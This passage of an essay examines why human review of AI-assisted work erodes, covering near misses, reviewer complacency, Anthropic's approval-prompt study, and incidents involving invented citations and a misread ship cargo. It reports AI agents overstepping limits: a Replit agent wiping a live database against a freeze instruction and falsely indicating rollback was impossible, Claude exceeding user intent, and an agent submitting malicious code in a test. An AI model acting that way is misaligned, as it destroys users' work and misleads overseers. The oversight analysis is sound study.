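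Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief won votes. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, and they estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, although it seems to have reduced disaster damage, by an estimated $7 or so per dollar within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run, after discounting. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. The $15 is an average over the projects the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that additional projects might return less.

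Another of the paper's results complicates the conclusion that voters ignore benefits they can't see. When Healy and Malhotra divided relief into payments to individuals and collective spending such as clearing debris, only the payments to individuals won votes for the president's party, even though debris is cleared in full view after a disaster. Perhaps voters were mainly rewarding money they received themselves. Healy and Malhotra couldn't properly test whether the same was true of preparedness, because only 0.4% of that spending went to individuals. They also found no sign that voters rewarded bigger preparedness projects, which ought to be easier to notice, though they had no measure of press coverage.

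*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% would put disaster prevention ahead of relief and 20% would do the opposite. Respondents also considered a governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on prevention or on relief. Spending more on prevention increased support for the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

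Both sets of results could be right. Everyone in the survey learned what the governor had done, whereas in an ordinary year the news covers relief but not a sound levee. Respondents also gave up nothing by supporting an imaginary governor, so the 3.3 may be too high. Gilens and colleagues looked for signs of the same preference in real votes and found that voters approved 82% of 11 state referendums on disaster prevention, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. These votes at least show no sign of hostility to prevention. Politicians may not realise this. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically believe that the public cares more about help after a disaster.

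The survey is fairly encouraging for human review because it suggests that people value prevention once they are told about it. A manager who sees only the hours reviewers charge may therefore lack information rather than foresight. Healy and Malhotra's result on individual payments is less encouraging, since a partner whose bonus depends on this quarter's billing may understand exactly what review prevents and still prefer the money.

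### Near misses that reassure

Sometimes a failure that didn't happen leaves a trace because it came close, but people may judge the near miss much as they would a success. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff rated the manager of a space project whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Only luck separated the near miss from the failure. Both groups rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

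Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do next. Participants who had information about earlier near misses chose a riskier option more often than participants without it. They seem to have felt safer without necessarily thinking that failure had become less likely, so Dillon and Tinsley distinguish felt risk from calculated risk. If that is right, giving a manager an accurate error rate may not undo the effect of a near miss.

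Suppose a consultant sends out an unreviewed report in which one revenue figure is ten times too large. The client never opens that page, and the consultant discovers the mistake a week later. The mistake did no harm, but it shows the consultant that unreviewed reports can contain errors of this size. If the firm only counts complaints, its records will show no problem with the report.

Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, which found that near misses lead to riskier decisions when people interpret them as disasters that did not occur. People who see the same event as a disaster that almost happened tend to become more careful. An article from AIHA, an association for occupational health and safety professionals, explains the difference as one between "resilient" near misses, where good work seems to have prevented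 the accident, and "vulnerable" ones, where luck seems to have prevented it. People can often see the same event either way.

When someone catches an error just in time, it matters whether they did so through review or by luck. If a partner finds an invented case during the scheduled check on the night before a filing, the check worked, though late. If the partner finds it only because a friend happened to mention the real case at dinner, the check failed and the firm was lucky. Both would be logged as "error caught before filing" unless somebody also recorded how the error was found. Leaders may be able to influence how staff see such events. *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014) describes a study, co-authored by the business professor Peter Madsen, in which NASA recognised more of its near misses when leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project.

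### Could the same argument defend a useless check?

The AIHA article also alludes to a joke about a man who snaps his fingers to keep elephants away. When somebody points out that there are no elephants, he takes this as proof that it works. A manager defending a pointless sign-off rule could similarly argue that the disasters it prevents are invisible and rare, that the credit goes to people who respond to crises, and that sceptics are mistaking luck for safety. These claims could all be true in a firm whose sign-off has never caught anything.

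The four mechanisms explain why a valuable check would look worthless, but a worthless check would look the same. In the worked example, a run of 500 drafts without a disaster is only about 1.6 times as likely with the best check as with a sign-off that never catches an error. The clean record therefore gives a manager almost no help in deciding whether to keep the sign-off.

To make the claim testable, its defenders have to say in advance which errors review should stop, roughly how many it should find, and what result would make them abandon the claim. Years without a disaster can't disprove the claim that review prevents disasters, but a firm might disprove within a month the claim that review removes at least half of the wrong figures from client reports, because ordinary defects are much more common than disasters. In the worked example, a thorough audit of 100 finished drafts would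 find about ten defects if nobody had checked them and about one if reviewers had given them the best check. Seeding drafts with errors would also help, though a firm would still need a separate estimate of what real defects cost, perhaps from refunds, insurance claims or other firms' failures.

The claim that organisations undervalue review because its benefits are hidden needs to be tested separately. A large firm could give half of its managers a monthly list of the errors that reviewers caught, with an estimate of what each would have cost, and give the other half only the hours spent on review. If hidden benefits are the problem, managers who see the list should cut less of the review that finds expensive errors. They might also cut more of the review that finds nothing, which would be just as useful to know. If both groups cut the same checks, the better explanation would be that managers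 are under pressure to save money now, or that they don't expect to be held responsible for the errors later.

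## Why reviewers check less when little goes wrong

Managers who can't see what review prevents may cut it, but review can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken it. The reviewer still opens and signs every draft but reads it less closely. This happens partly because attention fades when there is little to find, and partly because the amount of AI-assisted work can grow faster than the time people have to check it.

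### Looking for something that is rarely there

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because people do it unreliably, and then ask those people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. She cited research which found that even a motivated person can't keep paying attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. The operator also gets less practice as the machine improves, so when it does fail, they have to take over a half-forgotten task in unusual conditions.

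Later researchers called this lapse in monitoring "complacency". In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people did two parts of a simulated flight by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They had to catch the faults that the system missed. They caught about a third of them when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. People who only had to watch the gauges missed very few. So the participants could do the job, but they stopped looking at the gauges when they had other work, which most office reviewers also have.

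People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also stopped searching sooner when tools were rare. Similarly, the radiologists in Fanshawe's reanalysis spent less time on each image when they expected fewer abnormal ones.

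Some of these misses may have come from pressing "no" out of habit, since Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect mostly disappeared when people could correct an answer they had just given. Habit doesn't seem to explain the misses in clinics, though. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms with known results to the ordinary work of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is rare. Radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same cases in a session where half the women had cancer.

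Fewer defects can still escape when the AI improves, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. In the experiment with the tools, people missed about 1.6 tools per hundred pictures when one picture in ten had a tool, and 0.3 per hundred when one in a hundred did. Misses fell about fivefold when tools became ten times rarer. Catching a smaller share of rare errors isn't necessarily a failing, since by Lijo's formula checks should also be shorter when errors are rare. It is a failing when people shorten the check too much or when a missed error does great harm.

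### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic tested how well people read approval prompts in a study it published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check.

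The testers blocked 143 of the commands and the automated check blocked 937. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using the testers as well as the automated check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% of those the automated check missed, so they were a poor backup for it.

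Testers also got worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed level. This looks like fatigue or habit, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking through faster from the start. Fatigue within the session can't be the main reason testers missed so many dangerous commands, because they were already missing about 83% near the start. Perhaps they had picked up the habit of approving prompts long before the study, or couldn't tell what the commands would do, or didn't much care.

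The figures from ordinary use are consistent with users approving prompts out of habit. Users approve 97% of prompts about single actions, but in the same product they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. Plans come up less often, and they are about what the user wants, which the user knows best. But a user may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another, so the 39% doesn't show that people are good at finding errors in plans.

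Many users had stopped answering approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules to approve shell commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

Skipping the check could be a sensible use of time. If it takes ten seconds on average to spot a dangerous command, and missing one loses ten hours, then Lijo's threshold is one dangerous command in 3,600. A developer who answers a hundred prompts a day and meets a dangerous one less than once in about seven working weeks would lose less time by not reading them. The calculation changes for a developer working on a live customer database, where one command can destroy far more than ten hours' work.

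### How far the Anthropic study goes

Anthropic makes the product and benefits if users interrupt it less. Its announcement says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the company had argued earlier that approving every action adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and the study supports that position.

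The test environment affects the result more than the company's motives do. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and someone protecting six months of work might read more carefully. The dangerous command was also fixed, and the vendor had written it to be obvious. In real work, whether a command is dangerous often depends on what the user asked for, which the user knows and a tester following instructions may not.

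Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, both for harm and for how clearly the user had asked for the harmful action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users chose which mode to work in and may have chosen manual approval for riskier jobs, so this comparison can't establish how much of the difference was due to the automated check.

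*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article Anthropic's engineers published earlier in 2026, is more cautious. The automated check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. The check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of those actions were in the sample because an employee had refused them, so people evidently do catch dangerous commands when the work is their own. The engineers write that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reads every prompt carefully.

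The August study can't show how many people read carefully, but it makes it seem unlikely that most do. It is good evidence that a long series of small approval prompts, answered by people with little at stake, stops few dangerous commands. It is much weaker evidence about a developer who gets one prompt a day about something important.

Anthropic acted on the result at once, making auto mode the starting mode for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August. If the automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the ones customers are using).

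### Professionals who get wrong advice

Some of Anthropic's testers may not have understood the command. Doctors judging cases in their own field are less likely to have that problem, but they also accept wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with a chatbot's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for those who got only correct advice. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to check its output critically.

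The comparison is between wrong advice and right advice, so some of the gap comes from not having good advice. The doctors might have scored less than 85% without any advice, so it is difficult to say how much harm the wrong recommendations did. But if the doctors had checked every recommendation thoroughly, the errors should have made little difference.

Rosbach and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by asking 28 pathology experts to estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 7% of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon an estimate that had been right, though overall they still did better with the AI than without it. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make them more serious. The rate may be higher among people reviewing a finished draft, because they don't commit to their own answer first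 as these experts did.

Advice can also mislead by leaving things out. Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review programs, in some cases starting from an automatically generated review. Those given one mostly looked at the parts of the code it mentioned. They reported more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, suggest that automated help may draw attention to the easier problems. If so, a reviewer can correctly agree with every comment the AI makes and still miss the worst fault in the program.

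Mitchell and colleagues discuss these effects together in a position paper on AI agents. They describe approval fatigue, in which people answer so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them. The person answering is usually trying to finish their own task, so each request is an interruption. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": people get worse at reviewing over time because someone who only approves work gets little practice in doing it.

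One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. One reply is that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise a step in a plan already under way. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because Claude Code's experienced users approve less and interrupt more, and they may be adapting.

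The evidence that skills decline is better in medicine than in software. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the change and in 22.4% in the months afterwards. The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may also have changed, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

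### When the work outgrows the reviewers

An attentive reviewer can still run out of hours. Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* expresses the limit as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of pieces that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each needs at the required depth, and C is the review capacity available. If a firm produces 100 briefs a week and each needs a 12-minute check, the load is 20 hours a week. With 40 hours of capacity, the firm has twice what it needs.

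If the load grows at a rate g per year and capacity stays at s times the initial load, the load overtakes capacity after

ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

years. At 30% growth, the firm with twice the capacity it needs has ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years. Doubling capacity again buys another 2.6 years but takes twice as many people as the first doubling did. Steady hiring helps a little more. If the firm adds a tenth of its original capacity every year, it lasts about 3.9 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load only buys 11.4 years, according to Naito. To keep up for good, the firm would have to increase its reviewing staff by 30% every year or slow the growth of the work.

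A firm that passes the limit can leave some pieces unreviewed or spend less time on each. Here is what happens in the example if it takes the second course, with an error rate of 10% and Lijo's detection curve:

| | Now | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs per week | 100 | 371 |
| Reviewer hours per week | 20 | 40 |
| Checking time per brief | 12 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Errors found per week | 9.1 | 26.9 |
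| Errors that escape per week | 0.9 | 10.2 |
| Share of briefs in which reviewers find an error | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The reviewers now find three times as many errors, but they also miss eleven times as many. A manager who counts the errors found will think review is doing better than ever, and one who looks at the share of briefs with an error may think the AI has improved. Neither figure includes the errors reviewers miss, and Naito observes that institutions respond only to the errors they detect.

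Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits it to work that meets four conditions: errors can do severe harm, no mechanical test can settle whether the work is right, a person or organisation is accountable for it, and anyone may submit. Patent offices and scientific journals fit these conditions fairly well. Preprint authors who started using language models increased their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. Patent applications in Japan reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the November total, and the trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting.

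A consultancy doesn't fit so well, because it decides how many reports to produce. If its reviewers are overwhelmed, somebody agreed to that volume, and a manager can end the overload by accepting less work or producing shorter reports.

A more basic objection is that reviewers don't all have to be people. Auto mode can check ten times as many commands if Anthropic gives it ten times as much computing power, so its capacity can grow as fast as the load. As Naito replies, a fallible system must itself be verified when a person is accountable for the result, but verifying it needn't take more time as the volume grows. The 352 clean audits in Lijo's example are enough whether the firm produces a thousand drafts or a million. A firm would need new audits for each kind of work and each new model, and reviewers who can judge the result, but this is much less work than reading everything.

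### Code changes and supervising agents

Software teams show some of the strain that Naito's inequality predicts. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, reported in 2025 that developers on teams with high AI use merged 98% more code changes than those on teams with low use, and that review took 91% longer. The teams may have differed in ways besides AI use, and Faros has an interest in showing that managers need measurements.

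Each AI-written change may also take somewhat more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. That increase in L is modest next to the increase in V. The paper also cites research finding that many AI-written changes get no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing when there is any. Some of the unreviewed changes probably come from people working alone on small projects, so they aren't all signs of overload.

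Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that reviewers were willing to spend time on an AI-written change if its author had kept it small, explained the reason for it, tested it and agreed to look after it later. Reviewers didn't reject AI-written changes on principle, but they were more likely to postpone or turn down those that didn't meet these conditions. L therefore depends partly on the author of the change. However, these findings are based on what reviewers say they do, and they may act differently when tired.

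The most detailed figures on supervising agents come from Anthropic's own staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents that employees ran interactively worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The share of sessions devoted to "meta-work", such as planning for other agents and monitoring them, rose from 10% to 22%.

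Some teams could not read everything their agents produce. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, discusses estimates of how long a person would need to read a week's output from the agents at 250 words per minute. It would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of that output.

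These numbers are less alarming than they first look. Much of an agent's output is intermediate work that nobody needs to read, just as a partner doesn't read a junior lawyer's notes. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, notes that measuring idle agents by the clock counts a person going home for the night as a bottleneck. Hochstein adds that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The 22% is also rough. An automatic classifier produced it from 2,000 one-line summaries of chats, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. The figure counts sessions rather than hours, and it includes writing instructions as well as checking work.

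*Measuring AI R&amp;D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that the work needs and the oversight it gets. Counting every word the agents write exaggerates how much oversight is needed. Counting the hours reviewers have available may exaggerate how much the work gets, since a company with enough reviewers can still decide not to use them.

If the gap at Anthropic had become serious, its code would probably show it. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* compared code that agents wrote with code that the same people wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. It reports that developers deleted or reversed both kinds at similar rates, even though the number of code changes per engineer had risen about fivefold since December 2025. This is some evidence that review hasn't collapsed, or that the agents need less of it. But the comparison wouldn't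 reveal security faults that nobody has found yet, or a decline that affected both kinds of code equally, as might happen if the same overworked colleagues were reviewing both.

### How weak review comes to look unnecessary

Reviewers find fewer errors in each piece of work when their attention fades or they have too much to review. The firm may then conclude that the work contains fewer errors, and so cut review further.

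Lijo's numbers can be used to show when checking less leads a reviewer to find fewer errors and then check even less. Suppose 2% of drafts contain an error, for which the best check lasts 4.3 minutes. A check of that length finds 58% of the errors, so the reviewer corrects 1.15% of drafts. If the reviewer takes this as the error rate, the formula gives a check of 1.5 minutes next time. That finds only 26% of the errors, or about 0.5% of drafts. This apparent error rate is below the 0.85% at which checking becomes worthwhile, so the reviewer stops, even though 2% of drafts still contain an error.

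With an error rate of 10%, the same reasoning does almost no harm. The reviewer comes to believe that about 9.1% of drafts have an error and checks each for just under 12 minutes, which is close to ideal. A reviewer who starts with the right error rate keeps checking if that rate is above four times the threshold, or 3.4% in this example. Below that, reviewers eventually stop checking. So the spiral affects reviewers who have few errors to find, and more of them are likely to be in that position as the AI improves.

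At an error rate of 2%, skipping the check loses little time on average, because an unchecked draft takes 12 minutes and the best check only reduces that to 9.5. A backlog can do much more damage. If the error rate is 10% but reviewers have so many drafts that they can give each only 20 seconds, they will find an error in about 0.6% of drafts. A firm that mistook this for the true error rate would drop the check and lose an expected 60 minutes per draft, when a proper check would have reduced the total to 18.

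Real firms have some protection against this. Clients complain about wrong figures, and a manager who gets a complaint every week won't believe that errors are rare. The protection is weakest where errors stay hidden for long or the client can't recognise them. A firm can also correct for the errors its reviewers miss if it knows what share they catch, which it can estimate by planting known errors in the work.

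Mitchell and colleagues describe another feedback loop, this one involving the AI system itself. Developers often train and evaluate systems using signals such as whether the user approved the result. A tired reviewer may approve a confident summary that an alert one would have questioned. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training can favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careless approval still more likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not something they have observed, but it could happen without anyone intending it.

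Anthropic avoided one of these mistakes by testing people with planted commands before it replaced the prompts. But it measured how many they caught when answering dozens of prompts in a session. It didn't test how many they would catch if auto mode handled the routine commands and they reviewed only the few that could do serious damage.

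## What happened when AI-assisted work went out unchecked

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study could do no damage, but in the following cases real errors reached a government department, a court, a live database and a military command. Each time, some rule or check should have stopped them.

### A government report with invented sources

In 2025 Australia's employment department published a report of more than 200 pages that it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report assessed the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations. It cited academic works that don't exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment.

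A report like this normally needs a senior consultant's approval before it leaves the firm, and officials read it before publishing it. The errors got past both stages, though anyone at either could have exposed them by searching for the titles, which takes perhaps a minute each.

Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher who works on welfare law, found them after publication. He told the Associated Press that the first one he noticed was a book attributed to a colleague, with a title that seemed outside her field. The discovery was partly luck, since a reader who didn't know the colleague's work would have had little reason to look the book up.

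A corrected version published in October disclosed that the team had used a language model, which the first version had not mentioned. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee and accepted that some references were wrong, but did not say publicly that AI had invented them. The department said the report's substance and recommendations were unchanged.

Rudge argued that nobody should trust recommendations that rest on such a flawed foundation. Whether he is right depends on whether the recommendations relied on the false sources. If they came from examining the computer system, the false sources did little harm, and Deloitte could have left them out. If the sources did support the recommendations, it is odd that none of the recommendations had to change when the sources were removed.

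### A law firm's emergency motion

Lawyers have been caught filing invented cases since at least 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan imposed a $5,000 fine on two of them for a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

Three years later, the same thing happened at Sullivan & Cromwell, a firm with far more resources and one of the most prestigious on Wall Street. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion containing invented and misquoted legal authorities in a New York bankruptcy court, on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings.

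Sullivan & Cromwell's policies included two checks. The first was specific to AI. Lawyers had to complete training that told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual required them to check AI-generated citations independently before submitting anything to a court. The second was the firm's ordinary citation review, which applies whether or not AI was used. Andrew Dietderich, the partner responsible, told the judge in a letter that the team had not followed the AI rules and that the citation review had also missed the errors (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*).

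Opposing lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors. They had good reason to look, since a false citation in an opponent's motion helps their own client. When a consultancy writes a report for a client, no opposing side reads it with the same reason to look for errors.

The firm sent the court a list of corrections to the motion and several related documents. Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026) counts roughly 40, for errors including wrong page and volume numbers and quotations that do not appear in the cited cases. Dietderich's letter attributes some of the errors to manual error rather than AI, and a few corrections only brought citations into line with the legal style guide. The firm also had to review everything else it had filed in the matter. Above the Law estimates that the liquidators, who are trying to trace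 billions of dollars for victims of a scam operation, lost a couple of weeks.

Accounts of the cause differ. Dietderich says people didn't follow the rules, which suggests that the rules were sound. Above the Law argues that lawyers gradually edit more lightly once AI takes over the earlier steps, so a firm could have excellent rules and still have this problem. Time may also have been short, because this was an emergency motion.

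The firm's second review of its filings found more clerical errors, though no more AI-generated ones, so the firm's people could find mistakes that the first review had missed. This is weak evidence that the first review could have succeeded with more time or effort. The second group knew that the filings contained errors, and people search longer when they expect to find something.

A firm's ban on AI may not help if the work comes from outside the firm. Wilbur also describes a Canadian case in which a lawyer had banned AI tools at the firm. An appeal court still held the lawyer responsible for invented citations in a written argument that a contractor had drafted.

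### Counting the court cases

The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-invented material. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was only alleged. It does not include invented cases that nobody noticed.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database of these hallucinations held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Quarterly numbers have fallen from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

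Part of the fall may be due to delays in adding cases to the database. In early May it held 1,398 cases, at least 50 of them dated after 21 April, so at most 1,348 dated from before April. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, the November totals put that number at 1,406. Charlotin would then have added at least 58 of those cases after early May, and the figures for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

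The fall, if real, is surprising because lawyers' use of AI has been rising. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are mostly law students, used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Either AI tools now invent fewer cases or people check more citations before filing. A firm deciding how much to review would want to know which, since fewer inventions would be a reason to check less and better checking would be a reason to keep doing it.

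Most of the cases have little to do with review inside organisations. Of the 50 latest entries in early May, 28 involved people representing themselves, who usually had no colleague to check their work, and 18 involved lawyers. In Britain, Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64 of 100 entries to people without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers or their teams, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee's collection includes suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that it can't be used to compare how often different groups make errors.

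Charlotin and Lee draw different conclusions from their collections. Lee had expected better technology to solve the problem by now and still considers it significant, while Charlotin considers it fairly minor. Both have a commercial interest, as Charlotin has built a tool that checks references and Lee publishes his tracker to promote his practice as a barrister. Charlotin's interest gives him a reason to exaggerate the problem, so his view that it is fairly minor is somewhat more convincing.

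The counts are also skewed towards errors that are easy to prove. At least 42 of those 50 entries involved a source that didn't exist, which anyone with access to a legal database can confirm in minutes. Hicks warns that AI also produces arguments that subtly hurt the client. A judge who reads a weak argument will usually reject it without asking whether AI wrote it.

By early May, nine of the 18 lawyers in those entries had a financial penalty recorded against them, ranging from $1,000 to $17,200, with a median of $2,500. Checking a filing with 24 citations would cost $600 if each citation took five minutes to verify and the lawyer's time cost $300 an hour. With only a $2,500 fine at stake, that check would pay for itself only if at least 24% of unchecked filings led to a fine.

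But more than a fine is usually at stake. In the same 50 entries, courts struck out briefs, referred lawyers to their professional bodies and ordered some to pay the other side's costs. Some of the harm fell on people who had done nothing wrong. The Supreme Court of Georgia set aside a trial court's order and barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months after invented cases turned up in the prosecution's work and the judge's. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist, so both sides lost the benefit of a finished arbitration.

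### A deleted database

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose coding agent writes and runs programs from plain-language instructions. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

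The freeze was only an instruction in the chat. It would be misleading to call this a failure of Lemkin's attention, because nothing in the software made the agent wait for his answer and he never had a chance to refuse a command. Scripts could bypass Jarmak's approval queue in much the same way.

Lemkin discovered the loss himself. The agent's replies indicated that a rollback could not recover the data, but he tried one and it worked. If he had relied on those replies, he might have lost the data. He still lost some days of work and had much less confidence in the product. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

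An approval prompt might have prevented the deletion, since Lemkin had his own data to lose and was already worried about unwanted changes. But most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that was at least as clearly dangerous. A separate test database would have protected the records whether or not anyone read the prompt.

### A report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to intercept it. The report was wrong, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article published in September and based on four unnamed sources.

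An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined this with public information and classified intercepts, and misidentified the cargo. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that the analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

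The written rules for checking AI-assisted work were fairly vague. The Pentagon's AI principles require systems to be traceable and staff to exercise appropriate judgment in using them, but they don't specifically require an analyst to have a second person read the manifest. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's finding that different parts of the military and intelligence services follow different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

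Officials looked closely at the report only shortly before the operation, when armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air. They found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called off the boarding. The known harm was some wasted preparation. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is the source's judgment of what might have followed, and China might only have protested.

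Much of this is hard to verify. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify the ship's cargo or destination, and that US Central Command did not immediately comment. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The four sources may well be right, but an outsider can't tell whether the cargo was harmless or the evidence about it was too weak to act on.

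It is also unclear from the accounts whether a late review or luck kept this to a near miss. If officials always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the check worked, though it should have happened before the aircraft took off. But if someone just happened to become curious, nothing in the process would stop the next such report.

The standard format probably made the error harder to catch. An officer reading the finished report would see a familiar document and no sign that a chatbot had identified the cargo. The first version of Deloitte's report had the same problem. In the laboratory study that Jarmak describes, developers searched and verified more once they knew which code was machine-written. Telling readers where AI was used may therefore be an easy way to get better checks.

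AI may have made the mistake more likely, but people have made a very similar one without it. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical-weapon ingredients to Iran. The ship was stuck at sea for weeks before an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none of the chemicals. We would need Lijo's comparison of errors with and without AI, rather than a single case, to know whether chatbots make intelligence reports worse.

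### A successful refusal, and two outages without AI

During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, the maintainer of an open-source project rejected malicious code that an AI agent submitted, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

Reviewers reject bad code every day, and the public rarely hears about it. The public learned of this refusal because the institute was investigating its own test.

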